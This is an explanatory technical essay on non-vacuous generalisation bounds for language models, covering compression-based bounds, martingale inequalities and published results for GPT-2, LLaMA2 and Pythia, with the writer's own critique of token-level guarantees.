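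As with the image classifiers, the last steps are quantisation, which limits each entry of w to a few allowed values, and arithmetic coding. At three bits per entry, 40,000 entries take up 120,000 bits. Anyone with the file, the seed and the program can rebuild all 124 million weights exactly. This shortens only the network's description, and the rebuilt network is no smaller or faster to run than an ordinary GPT-2.

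### The bounds and the bit budget

Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to get their bound of 12.12 bits per token for the smallest GPT-2. LoRA without the random subspace gave a looser but still non-vacuous bound of 13.09 bits. For larger versions, with 354 to 849 million parameters, the SubLoRA bounds ranged from 11.95 to 12.10 bits. The number of parameters barely affects these bounds because the description contains only w, although the effect of size differs between bounding methods.

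The formula can be turned round to estimate how much information the certified model was allowed to contain. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits per token. If its loss on the training sample was about the same, which is likely for such a compressed model, then the margins account for the remaining 1.59 bits. With α = 0.1, the subsampling margin takes 0.23 of that and leaves 1.36 for the description:

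> 1.36 = 18.79 × √( log 1/P(h) / 2m ), with m = 8 million

This gives log 1/P(h) ≈ 84,000 nats, or about 120,000 bits (15 kilobytes), which is roughly one bit for every thousand parameters. The estimate depends on α, and is about 10 kilobytes for α = 0.01 and 23 kilobytes for α = 0.5.

The same arithmetic shows why a non-vacuous bound is out of reach for the ordinary model, whose bound is 70.76 bits. Its validation loss is 4.35 bits, which leaves much more room below the threshold of 15.62. After smoothing and subsampling, about 10.9 bits remain for the complexity term, enough for a description of roughly 8 million bits, or one megabyte. A non-vacuous bound would therefore require compressing GPT-2 to one bit per 16 parameters, about 250 times smaller than its 16-bit weights, without making its predictions worse. Storing each parameter in two bits already gives a complexity term of 62 bits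 per token.

The bound on the top-1 error is 96.41%, compared with 99.998% for random guessing. This is probably less impressive than the 12.12-bit bound. It guarantees that the model's top-ranked token is right at least 3.59% of the time. Always guessing "the", which makes up about one in twenty words of English prose, would do about as well. The measured error must have been lower than the bound, because a 15-kilobyte description and the subsampling together add about eight percentage points to the bound.

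This model can't be a store of its training text, because its description takes up only 15 kilobytes. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, measured OpenWebText at 41.2 gigabytes, with a median document of 3,185 characters, so the description is about as large as five such documents. Whatever lowers the model's loss across eight million documents must be something they share. That might still be little more than which tokens are common. Lotfi and colleagues also tried shuffled text to see how much token order contributes.

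### How independent the documents are

All of this assumes that the eight million documents are independent draws from one source. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies related theory to language models, describes the need for such an assumption as "a severe theoretical weakness" in linguistic domains. The paper calls it reasonable to treat chunks of text as independent when a data loader feeds them to the model that way, but acknowledges that internet text doesn't really have this structure.

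OpenWebText is cleaner than most web corpora. Elazar and colleagues counted 8,005,939 documents in it and found no exact duplicates. Its builders had also removed near-copies, documents whose five-word sequences overlapped by more than half. But they cut every text longer than 100,000 characters into pieces and counted the pieces as separate documents, even though pieces of the same book are related.

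Shared passages are much more common than shared documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) looked for repeated stretches of 400 characters, about an eighth of the length of a median document. OpenWebText contains millions of such stretches that occur ten times or more, typically text such as quotations, adverts and stock paragraphs that many sites carry. Pages can also be related without sharing any wording, for example when dozens of outlets report the same sports match.

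Lotfi and colleagues answer that independence depends on the sampling method. If someone picks web pages at random from a fixed, very large collection, the picks are independent even if many of the pages are copies or report the same events, just as two draws from an urn are independent even if most of the balls are red. If a tenth of the collection is about football, the population risk reflects that proportion.

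The answer is right in this idealised setting, and it shows that documents aren't dependent merely because they are related. It's less clear that it applies to OpenWebText. The builders took the pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather than drawing pages at random from a larger collection, and a big news story produces many links at once. The pieces of a long text also enter the corpus together or not at all. Different events would have produced different bursts of links, and the bound doesn't cover that variation unless one treats the corpus as a random draw from an imagined larger web.

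It is possible to work out how much dependence the result could survive. Suppose the documents come in groups of k, with any amount of dependence inside a group and none between groups. Each group's average loss then lies in an interval of width Δ, so the theorem still holds if m/k replaces m, and the description-length term grows by a factor of √k. With the estimates above, the bound becomes

> 10.53 + 0.23 + 1.36 √k

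For k = 4 the bound is 13.5 bits, and it reaches the 15.62-bit threshold when k is about 13. Pairs and small clusters of related pages would therefore weaken the bound but leave it non-vacuous. If the typical page belonged to a group of 20, this model would no longer have a non-vacuous bound, though a more compressed one might. Treating a whole group as one example is pessimistic, because pages that share a paragraph or a topic still differ in most of their text.

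Overlap also causes trouble for the obvious alternative, testing the model on a held-out validation set. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that overlap with the training text affected more than 4% of the validation set of standard datasets. A model that has memorised passages can score better on such a set than on new text. This is hardly a worry for a model that fits in 15 kilobytes, but it could be for an ordinary one.

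### The quality of the certified model

The main criticism of these bounds is that they cover a very bad language model. Lotfi and colleagues themselves write in their follow-up paper of July 2024 that the compressed GPT-2 variants produce ungrammatical text, and that it is therefore unclear what one can learn from the bounds about better models. Finzi and colleagues write that compression by a factor of more than 100 "cripples model performance".

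The bound of 12.12 bits is 7.77 bits above the validation loss of the ordinary GPT-2. Only 1.59 of those bits come from the theorem's margins. The other 6.18 are the difference in loss between the ordinary model and the compressed one, so a sharper inequality could have reduced the gap by at most about a fifth. To get a much lower bound, the researchers needed to allow a longer description of the model, which required a larger sample.

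Lotfi and colleagues trace the problem to the number of documents. With so few examples, only compression methods that drastically change pretraining give a non-vacuous bound, and even these bounds become vacuous for models with billions of parameters. Their follow-up counts tokens instead of documents, but its guarantee about new text is weaker. It gives non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and generates good prose. The only compression is quantisation after ordinary training, so the criticism about ungrammatical text doesn't apply to these later bounds.

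## Bounds that count every token

Document-level bounds use only about one data point for every 1,100 tokens, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples. In their follow-up, Lotfi and colleagues replace it with an inequality that allows dependent examples, so that every one of the nine billion tokens in OpenWebText counts as a data point. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it limits the loss only on contexts that occur in the sample.

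### Martingale differences

A gambler bets on tosses of a fair coin, choosing each stake, up to ten dollars, after seeing the earlier results. Her gains are not independent, since she may raise her stake after a losing streak. But whatever has happened so far, her expected gain on the next toss is zero. Mathematicians call such gains martingale differences, and their running total a martingale.

A language model's losses contain a sequence of this kind. Suppose a document begins "The ship sailed at", and the source continues this context with "dawn" half the time and "noon" the other half. A model gives the two words probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32, so its loss is 3 bits for "dawn" and 5 bits for "noon", and its expected loss is 4 bits. The difference between expected and actual loss is then +1 for "dawn" and −1 for "noon", so it averages to zero. At the next position the context includes whichever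 word came up, and the expected loss may be different, but the difference between expected and actual loss again averages to zero, given everything before it.

Azuma's inequality, which Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967, limits how far such differences can add up. Let Zᵢ be the difference at token i, and suppose that, given the preceding tokens, it lies in an interval of width Δᵢ. Then for any t > 0:

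> The average of Z₁, …, Zₘ is at least t with probability at most exp(−2mt²/Δ̂²), where Δ̂² is the average of the Δᵢ².

If all the widths are equal, this formula is the same as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding noted in 1963 that his argument extends to martingale differences. The proof deals with one term at a time and requires only that each term has a limited range and an average of zero given the past.

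### The token-level theorem

The rest of the derivation is the same as for the description-length theorem, with Azuma's inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Write cᵢ for the context of token i, meaning the tokens before it, xᵢ for the token that actually occurred, and Xᵢ for a token drawn afresh from the source given the same context. The theorem is:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once:
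>
> (1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | cᵢ) | cᵢ ] ≤ (1/m) Σ −log₂ p_h(xᵢ | cᵢ) + Δ̂ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m ]

The right-hand side is still the empirical risk plus a complexity term, but m is now the number of tokens. The left-hand side is the model's expected loss when the source redraws each next token given its context in the sample, averaged over all positions. This differs from the population risk because the contexts stay fixed. For example, if the sample contains "The ship sailed at dawn" and the source redraws the last word as "noon", the context at the next position still ends in "dawn".

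The dependence between tokens still matters, but it now affects the left-hand side of the bound. On the page that repeats one sentence a hundred times, the source is almost certain to continue in the same way after a few repetitions, so a redrawn token is nearly always the original one. These tokens count in full towards m, but they also count in full on the left-hand side, where they make the guarantee easier to satisfy and less informative.

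Lotfi and colleagues assume that the documents are independent draws and build the sequence by joining them with end-of-text markers. They also stop the model from attending to anything before the latest marker, so each context lies within one document. Azuma's inequality would hold without independent documents, but tokens would then be redrawn conditional on all the earlier documents too. If a page were copied from one of those documents, the next token would be close to certain.

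The paper considers an easier method: list every pair of context and next token in a corpus, train on a random subset, and apply the old theorem. This gives a valid bound, but nobody trains language models on scattered pairs, and the bound would cover only the remaining pairs in the list.

### The effect of a larger sample

With the smallest GPT-2 stored at two bits per parameter and the same smoothing (α = 0.1), the complexity term falls from 62 bits per token when the sample is eight million documents to 1.84 bits per token when it is nine billion tokens.

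Similar arithmetic shows why models with billions of parameters come within reach. Lotfi and colleagues evaluate Meta's LLaMA models on Amber, a public training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. As an illustration, take exactly two bits per weight and ignore the small terms:

| Parameters | Description length | Square-root factor | Complexity term for Δ̂ = 18.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 14 billion bits | 0.064 | 1.2 bits per token |
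| 70 billion | 140 billion bits | 0.20 | 3.6 bits per token |

The value 18.1 corresponds to α = 0.1 and LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Ten times as many parameters make the term about three times as large, because of the square root. Both terms are far below the threshold of 14.97 bits, so the empirical risk can be large without pushing the bound above the threshold.

As in the earlier paper, the researchers estimate the empirical risk on a random subsample, here 10,000 individual tokens. They add a second margin to account for the subsampling, about 0.2 bits in this illustration.

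### Compression when bits are cheap

SubLoRA is too restrictive now that the bound allows a much longer description of the model. Lotfi and colleagues tried two other ways to train GPT-2 with fewer free parameters. The first makes each weight matrix the Kronecker product of two small matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix could be the product of a 32 × 32 and a 24 × 24 matrix, which together have 1,600 entries instead of 589,824. The second uses Monarch matrices. A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices that are zero outside square blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering of coordinates between them. A 1,024 × 1,024 Monarch matrix with 32 blocks in each factor has 65,536 parameters instead of about a million. The reordering lets every input affect every output even though each block is small.

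The other approach, post-training quantisation, rounds a model's weights after training, leaving the training itself unchanged. For GPT-2, the researchers limited the weights to a few allowed values, as in their earlier work. For LLaMA, they used public versions that others had quantised with QuIP#. Its predecessor, QuIP, rounds the weights so that each layer's outputs change little on typical inputs, which matters more than keeping each weight close to its original value. It first multiplies the weights by random orthogonal matrices to make them easier to round. The description length is the size of the quantised file after compression with gzip.

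They also refined prediction smoothing. A small extra layer computes a separate α for each context, instead of using one for all tokens, so the model can smooth heavily where its prediction is likely to be badly wrong and lightly elsewhere. They tune this layer after training to minimise the bound, which gives noticeably lower bounds than the best single α. The usual form of Azuma's inequality requires interval widths fixed in advance, but these widths depend on the context. The fix is to list some candidate values for Δ̂ beforehand, divide δ among them, and use the smallest one that is large enough. With billions of tokens, this loosens the bound only negligibly.

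### The bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2

These are the token-level bounds on OpenWebText:

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 124M trained with SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.44% |
| GPT-2 124M trained with Kronecker structure | 8.03 | 80.80% |
| GPT-2 124M trained with LoRA | 7.85 | 78.15% |
| GPT-2 124M trained with Monarch matrices | 7.65 | 75.87% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 124M, then quantised | 7.61 | 74.82% |
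| Ordinary GPT-2 355M, then quantised | 8.50 | 79.19% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 774M, then quantised | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.998% |

The LoRA and SubLoRA rows differ in more than the random subspace. The LoRA version also covers more layers and trains some parameters that the original SubLoRA left at their starting values. But when the researchers gave SubLoRA the same improvements, its bound fell only to 10.44. Adding a random subspace to the Kronecker structure also raised its bound, from 8.03 to 10.02. Random subspaces had made the first non-vacuous bounds possible, but they made the bounds in these experiments worse.

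The model with no special training has the best bound. In the samples that Lotfi and colleagues print, it produces a fluent but invented news item about omega-3 fatty acids, while the SubLoRA model from the first paper produces fragments like "th he the startedt at its".

A bound of 7.61 bits corresponds to choosing among about 195 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary GPT-2's validation loss, so there is still a wide gap. The bounds for LLaMA2 are much closer to the losses that people measure for such models. On Amber they are, in bits per token:

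| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-7B, chat version | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.83 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-13B, chat version | 4.77 | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA2-70B, chat version | 6.40 | 7.08 | 7.68 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 | 14.97 |

(The paper's summary table gives 4.51 for the 13B model and 6.39 for the 70B model. The second number is probably a mix-up, because the error rates printed beside it are those of the 70B chat version in the full results.)

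For LLaMA2-7B, the bound on the top-1 error is about 47.5%. This means that if the next tokens were redrawn for the contexts in the sample, the model's first choice would match at least 52.5% of the time. The best document-level bound guaranteed a top-1 accuracy of only 3.59%, but it applied to new documents.

In both tables, the bounds get worse as models get larger. The larger LLaMA models have lower losses on Amber, but only by fractions of a bit, since all the losses lie roughly between 2.6 and 3 bits per token. When the amount of data stays the same, the complexity term grows by more than the loss falls. For the same reason, two bits per weight gives better bounds than four, even though coarser rounding makes the predictions worse. The ranking in these tables therefore mostly reflects file size, and is not evidence that LLaMA2-70B generalises worse than LLaMA2-7B.

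The chat versions, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have bounds about 0.26 bits higher than the originals at two bits per weight. Lotfi and colleagues take this to show that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts generalisation in next-token prediction. But a chat model's file is about as large as the original's, so nearly all of the difference must come from the empirical risk. The chat models predict web text and code less well, which is unsurprising after training for something else. Their generalisation gap may be no larger, and the bounds don't measure how well they predict dialogue.

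### Why LLaMA's unknown training data do not matter

Meta has not disclosed which texts it trained these models on, so nobody outside the company can say how much of Amber was among them. The bound holds regardless, because its conditions concern only how the sample was produced and whether the code was chosen without looking at the sample.

If LLaMA2-7B had never seen any of Amber, the corpus would be a test set. Because the model would not have been fitted to that data, the bound would need no penalty for the model's description length. It would be far tighter, with hardly any margin beyond the one for subsampling. If the model had trained on all of Amber, the full penalty would be necessary. Lotfi and colleagues include the full penalty, so their bound holds whether the model saw none, some or all of Amber.

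The explanation is a little weaker, though, because the empirical risk here may mix training loss and test loss in unknown proportions. The LLaMA results certify good predictions on Amber's contexts, but they don't show how much of that performance needed explaining. The GPT-2 rows for quantised models have a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI trained these models on its own WebText, not OpenWebText.

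### Antibody sequences

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that fixed contexts suit antibody design well. An antibody is a protein, which a model can read as a string of tokens, most of which stand for one of 20 amino acids. Biologists looking for a better antibody often start with a known sequence and try changing individual amino acids. A model that proposes such changes works from that sequence, which may well be in the training set.

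The researchers trained three models on about 908,000 clonal families, which are groups of related antibodies that the immune system developed to bind a target. Each training example strings together at least 25 sequences from one family. After quantisation, the bounds were 2.41 bits per token for 377 million parameters, 2.06 for 212 million and 1.62 for 94 million, compared with 4.86 for guessing. The three models' validation losses were almost identical, so the model with the smallest file had the best bound.

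The theorem covers predictions of the next amino acid only when the sequence before it appears in the sample. Once a biologist accepts a mutation, the context for every later position includes that mutation and is generally no longer in the sample, so the theorem generally does not cover those positions. It does not cover newly discovered antibodies either.

### New contexts

The serious objection to token-level bounds is that they don't cover text with new contexts, which is what people mostly use language models on. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for contexts seen in training, "but not on data with contexts that are different". After the first dozen or so words, almost none of the contexts in a new document appear in any training document.

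A lookup table that stores every training document can have a low loss on redrawn tokens. If a redrawn token matches the original 40% of the time, a table that gives the stored token a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has an expected loss of about 10.3 bits. This is well below the threshold of 15.62, although the table has learned nothing that helps on new text. Unlike in document-level bounds, the threshold alone therefore doesn't rule out lookup tables, but their description length still does. Storing OpenWebText takes 39 billion bits even at GPT-2's rate of 4.35 bits per token, and the complexity term for such a table exceeds 18 bits.

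The second, more troubling model adds to the quantised GPT-2 a filter that recognises the opening twenty tokens of every training document. If the filter accepts a document, the model predicts as usual. Otherwise it guesses uniformly from the twenty-first token on. A filter that wrongly accepts only one new document in a thousand needs about ten bits per training document, or 80 million bits in all. At two bits per parameter, this raises the complexity term from 1.84 to 2.11 bits per token. The empirical risk doesn't change, because the filter accepts every training document. The token-level bound is therefore only about 0.3 bits worse than for GPT-2 without the filter, even though the model does hardly better than guessing on almost all new documents.

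No one expects training to produce such a thing, and GPT-2's loss on validation text shows that it didn't. But that knowledge comes from the validation text. The token-level theorem gives nearly the same guarantee for both models, so it can't be the reason to believe that GPT-2 copes with new contexts. (A document-level bound for the model with the filter would be vacuous, as it should be, since ten bits per document is far more than that kind of bound can afford.)

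Lotfi and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that the next token is usually far from certain even when the context is known. They sampled contexts from Amber, used LLaMA2-7B to estimate the distribution of the next token, and found that its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the token, was often high. Entropy fell somewhat as the context grew but then levelled off, and was about as high after 768 tokens as after 128. They argue that a model therefore can't do well on redrawn tokens by repeating what it saw, so a non-vacuous bound requires generalisation.

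This reply counts somewhat against pure repetition, although the lookup table shows that "non-vacuous" is too weak a standard. The LLaMA2-7B bound of 4.28 bits would meet a stricter one. The entropy may also be an overestimate, because an imperfect model tends to spread its probabilities more widely than the true source does. More importantly, the reply is about new tokens after old contexts, and the model with the filter predicts those as well as GPT-2 does.

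The other reply is empirical. The researchers approximated the left-hand side of the theorem for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the next token in 10,000 contexts from Amber. They compared the results with Radford and colleagues' scores for the same models on standard language tasks, which do involve new contexts. The correlation was 97.9% with average accuracy and 99.1% with average perplexity (two raised to the loss in bits). In a second comparison, the bounds themselves, for three sizes of GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA, correlated 98.9% with perplexity and 99.4% with error.

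Four points from one family of models are very weak evidence. Larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, so any quantity that improves steadily with size will correlate strongly with these scores. For example, the logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of about 97% with average accuracy and about −97% with average perplexity on the same scores. The test also uses LLaMA2-7B in place of the true source of the text, so it partly measures how closely each GPT-2 model agrees with a better language model. The result also depends on which bounds one picks. For the ordinary GPT-2 models after quantisation, the bounds rise from 7.61 to 10.47 bits as the models get larger, while the task scores improve.

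### Guarantees that reach new documents

Extending the token-level theorem to the population risk would require showing that the model's expected loss on the contexts in the sample is close to its expected loss on contexts in general. Because the model was trained on the sample, this is another generalisation problem, and the independent units are again documents. Lotfi and colleagues say that a goal for future work is a bound that uses both the independence between documents and the dependence within them.

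A bound can cover new documents and still tighten as the number of tokens grows if theorists assume more about text. For N independent sequences of T tokens each, *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds the expected generalisation gap by a term that shrinks with the square root of NT, the total number of tokens. The complexity measure is the mutual information between the training data and the learned model. But the proof assumes that a prediction depends on only the last ρ tokens and that the text forgets its past at a known rate, and the bound contains a factor proportional to 1 + 2ρ. For a context of 1,024 tokens, 1 + 2ρ is 2,049, so the bound is more useful for simple Markov sources than for GPT-2.

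Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume a statistical model of text in which the probability of the next token is a product of two factors. One factor is common to all documents, and the other depends on a hidden topic or setting drawn separately for each document. They bound how far a trained transformer's prediction falls short of the best possible one on a new document. One part of the bound grows roughly with the number of parameters divided by the number of documents. The smallest GPT-2 has 15 parameters per document on OpenWebText, so the bound can't give a useful number for it. They aimed to find how the error scales with the size of the network, the vocabulary and the data, and they say that their model is not meant to generate text.

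The papers that compute bounds for real models still hold the contexts fixed. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtains the tightest bounds so far for compute-optimal models by using a much shorter description of what the model learned, but it bounds the same average over contexts in the sample. The paper calls this average the "tokenwise expected (population) risk", which is easy to misread as a claim about new documents. Its theorem comes from Finzi and colleagues, who improved the right-hand side of the inequality. Azuma's inequality gives a penalty based on the full range of the loss at every token, even where the loss hardly varies, and they found a way to reduce it.

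## How variation in the loss tightens the bound

With the smoothing used for GPT-2 (α = 0.1), a token's loss can lie anywhere in an interval 18.8 bits wide. In the example of the ship that sails at dawn or at noon, the loss was either 3 or 5 bits, but Azuma's inequality, which Lotfi and colleagues used, still depends on the full 18.8-bit width. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with an inequality that depends on how much the losses actually vary.

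### Variance instead of range

Suppose the gambler, who may stake up to ten dollars on each toss of a fair coin, always stakes one dollar. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of her winnings is only $100, but Azuma's inequality gives a 95% limit of about $2,450 on them because it allows for a ten-dollar stake on every toss.

David Freedman published a better inequality for such cases in 1975. Take n martingale differences, none of them larger than M, and add up their variances, each computed given what came before. If this total is at most W, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

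> average difference ≤ √(2W log(1/δ)) / n + M log(1/δ) / 3n

The gambler's total variance is 10,000, so the first term limits her winnings to $245 and the second adds $10 to that limit. The ten-dollar cap appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n, whereas the first usually shrinks as 1/√n. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses Freedman's inequality to replace the range with the variance in the dominant term.

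For text, W is unknown because the variance of the loss on the next token depends on the true probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next, and the sample contains only one of those tokens.

### The model as its own forecaster

Measuring how far each loss lies from a forecast made before the token appears avoids this problem. Finzi and colleagues use the entropy of the model's predicted distribution as the forecast, which is the average loss the model would have if its predictions were correct. If a model gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each, the forecast is 2 bits and the loss is 2 bits whichever token occurs, so the loss doesn't vary even though the next token is uncertain. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the forecast is 0.47 bits, and the loss is 0.15 bits if the first token occurs and 3.32 bits if the second does.

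The inequality follows from an argument about betting. From here on, losses are in nats and logarithms are natural. Write Xₖ for the loss on token k, Yₖ for the forecast, and Δ for the most by which a loss can exceed its forecast. Then Aₖ = (Yₖ − Xₖ)/Δ is never below −1. Choose a number s between 0 and 1, and imagine a player who starts with one dollar and whose wealth at each token is multiplied by

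> (1 + sAₖ) / (1 + s × the expected value of Aₖ given the context)

This factor is never negative and averages to one, so the game is fair and the player's expected wealth remains one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with more than 1/δ dollars is at most δ. Taking the logarithm of the final wealth, and using log(1 + x) ≤ x for the denominators, gives

> average of (expected loss − actual loss) ≤ (Δ/s) × [ C + average of v(sAₖ) ], where v(x) = x − log(1 + x)

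For one model and one value of s, C is log(1/δ) divided by the number of tokens. To cover every model at once, each model again gets a share of δ according to its description length. A further division of δ allows researchers to try a finite set K of values for s and keep the best. For a description of L bits and a sample of D tokens, this makes

> C = (L log 2 + log(|K|/δ)) / D

So C is essentially the description length per token. The second logarithm hardly matters, because with 1,000 values of s and δ = 0.01 it adds only 11.5 nats to a description of millions or billions of nats.

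Everything on the right-hand side can now be computed from the sample and the model. The forecast doesn't need to be accurate for the bound to hold, but a bad forecast makes the last term larger. For small x, v(x) is about x²/2, so that term is roughly proportional to the mean squared deviation from the forecast. If σ is the root mean square deviation, the right-hand side is roughly ΔC/s + sσ²/(2Δ).

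When C is very small, the best s is well below 1 and the margin is about σ√(2C). Azuma's inequality gives Δ√(C/2) for an interval of width Δ. The two margins are equal when σ is Δ/2, the largest standard deviation possible on that interval, and the variance-based margin is lower for any smaller σ. When C is around 0.1, as in the experiments below, the best s is close to 1 and the margin is about ΔC + σ²/(2Δ). The full range Δ is then multiplied by C instead of √C, which is 0.1 instead of 0.32 when C = 0.1.

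The idea of replacing an unknown variance with observed deviations is older than the inequality of Finzi and colleagues, which they present as new. *Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Martingales* refines Freedman's inequality in this way for online learning, and *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency* (2023) notes that various related results exist. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, proved a version that allows any forecast made before the observation, and pointed out that better forecasts give narrower intervals on average. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) constructs intervals of this kind that, as the sample grows, become as narrow as those from Bernstein's inequality, which requires the true variance. For language models, Finzi and colleagues add a forecast that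 is already available from each prediction.

### The gap term by term

After prediction smoothing and quantisation, the bound is

> expected loss ≤ training loss + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The left-hand side refers to the quantised, smoothed model, and the training loss is that of the original. (The theorem as printed applies the smoothing to the risks. It should mix probabilities, as in the paper's own smoothing lemma and in the restatement by Qiu and colleagues.)

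With C = 0.1, the first penalty, C log V, adds as much loss as guessing one token in ten at random. The loss variation Σ (a single number here, not a summation sign) captures the part of the margin that depends on the deviations between losses and forecasts. The smoothing term, √(2C), is larger than it needs to be. For C = 0.104 it is 0.46 nats, while the calculation behind it gives 0.34. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

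Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter, 20 training tokens per parameter and Σ = 0.1. These values give C = 3 × 0.693/20 = 0.104. They put the gap at about 1.8 nats, compared with a loss of about 11 nats for guessing. However, the terms other than the quantisation gap add up to only 1.6 nats. Azuma's inequality with the same C and the best choice of α gives about 3.0 nats, so the new inequality nearly halves the penalty.

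### The Pythia models

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from research on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the loss is lowest when model size and the amount of text grow in roughly equal proportion. People often shorten this to a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, as Kumar, Ankner and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal.

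Finzi and colleagues tested their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all the models on the same corpus, the Pile, and published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can pick the checkpoint at which each model had seen the compute-optimal amount of text. Finzi and colleagues quantised the checkpoints to four bits per parameter with GPTQ, a rounding method with the same aim as QuIP, and set δ to 0.01.

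The loss variation fell with the number of parameters N, approximately as

> Σ = 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54)

This gives 0.75 for the smallest model, 0.39 for one billion parameters and 0.31 for 6.9 billion. The fitted curve levels off above zero, as expected, since even a perfect predictor has a higher loss on rare words than on common ones.

The table applies the formula to these values, assuming exactly four bits per parameter and leaving out the quantisation gap. All figures except C are in nats per token.

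| Term | Three-bit example | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| C log V | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| √(2C) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Sum of the three terms | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.14 |

A gap of 2.14 nats is 3.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly over Pythia's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so the bounds are non-vacuous by a wide margin. Most of the gap comes from C log V, and smoothing contributes the second-largest share.

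The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is missing from the bounds because GPTQ failed on it. The reason may be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and usually falls towards the end of a run. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked quantisation error through the training of several open models. In SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, the error rose early on, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens and then jumped when the learning rate fell. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had seen 240 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, so most of its learning-rate decay was over. The smallest Pythia model had seen only 1.4 billion tokens and was still near the start of its training.

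For the other Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that the quantisation gap shrinks as models grow. Other studies disagree about the general trend. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fitted a formula to more than 1,500 quantised Pythia checkpoints, in which the gap is proportional to D^0.525/N^0.226, where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. If D = 20N, the gap doubles with every tenfold increase in model size. Kumar and colleagues, who trained their own models, found that the gap depends mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters, so at a fixed ratio it would stay about the same. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that both formulas fail to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets of up to 100 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate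 constant until a final decay, and found that the quantisation error after the decay was similar for every budget.

The disagreement matters little for the bounds in the table. Even the pessimistic formula predicts a gap of only 0.035 nats for a seven-billion-parameter model at four bits and 20 tokens per parameter, while the other penalties add up to more than 2 nats.

### What has to shrink with scale

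The inequality is proved, but the claim in the paper's title that compute-optimal models "provably generalize better with scale" also depends on measured trends in the inequality's terms. At a fixed number of bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is the same for every model size, so the two largest terms, C log V and √(2C), don't shrink. According to the fitted curve, making the model a hundred times larger reduces the loss-variation term by about 0.17 nats, and further growth could reduce it by at most another 0.02. The bound on the expected loss still improves, mostly because larger models have a lower training loss. But the certified gap levels off at about 2.1 nats unless the description length per token falls.

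Using more text per parameter would lower C. Kumar and colleagues give a ratio of about 2,000 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama-3-8B, which makes C a hundred times smaller than at the compute-optimal ratio. This benefit comes from more data, not from scale as such, but the extra data also makes rounding more of a problem. The formula in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* predicts a gap of about 0.4 nats for such a model at four bits, so using more bits for each weight would probably help.

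The other possibility is that larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues give a reason to expect this, based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in particular directions. Most are close to zero in a trained network, so rounding errors in most directions barely raise the loss. With rounding methods like QuIP, the increase in loss at a given number of bits is at most proportional to T²/N, where T is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues.

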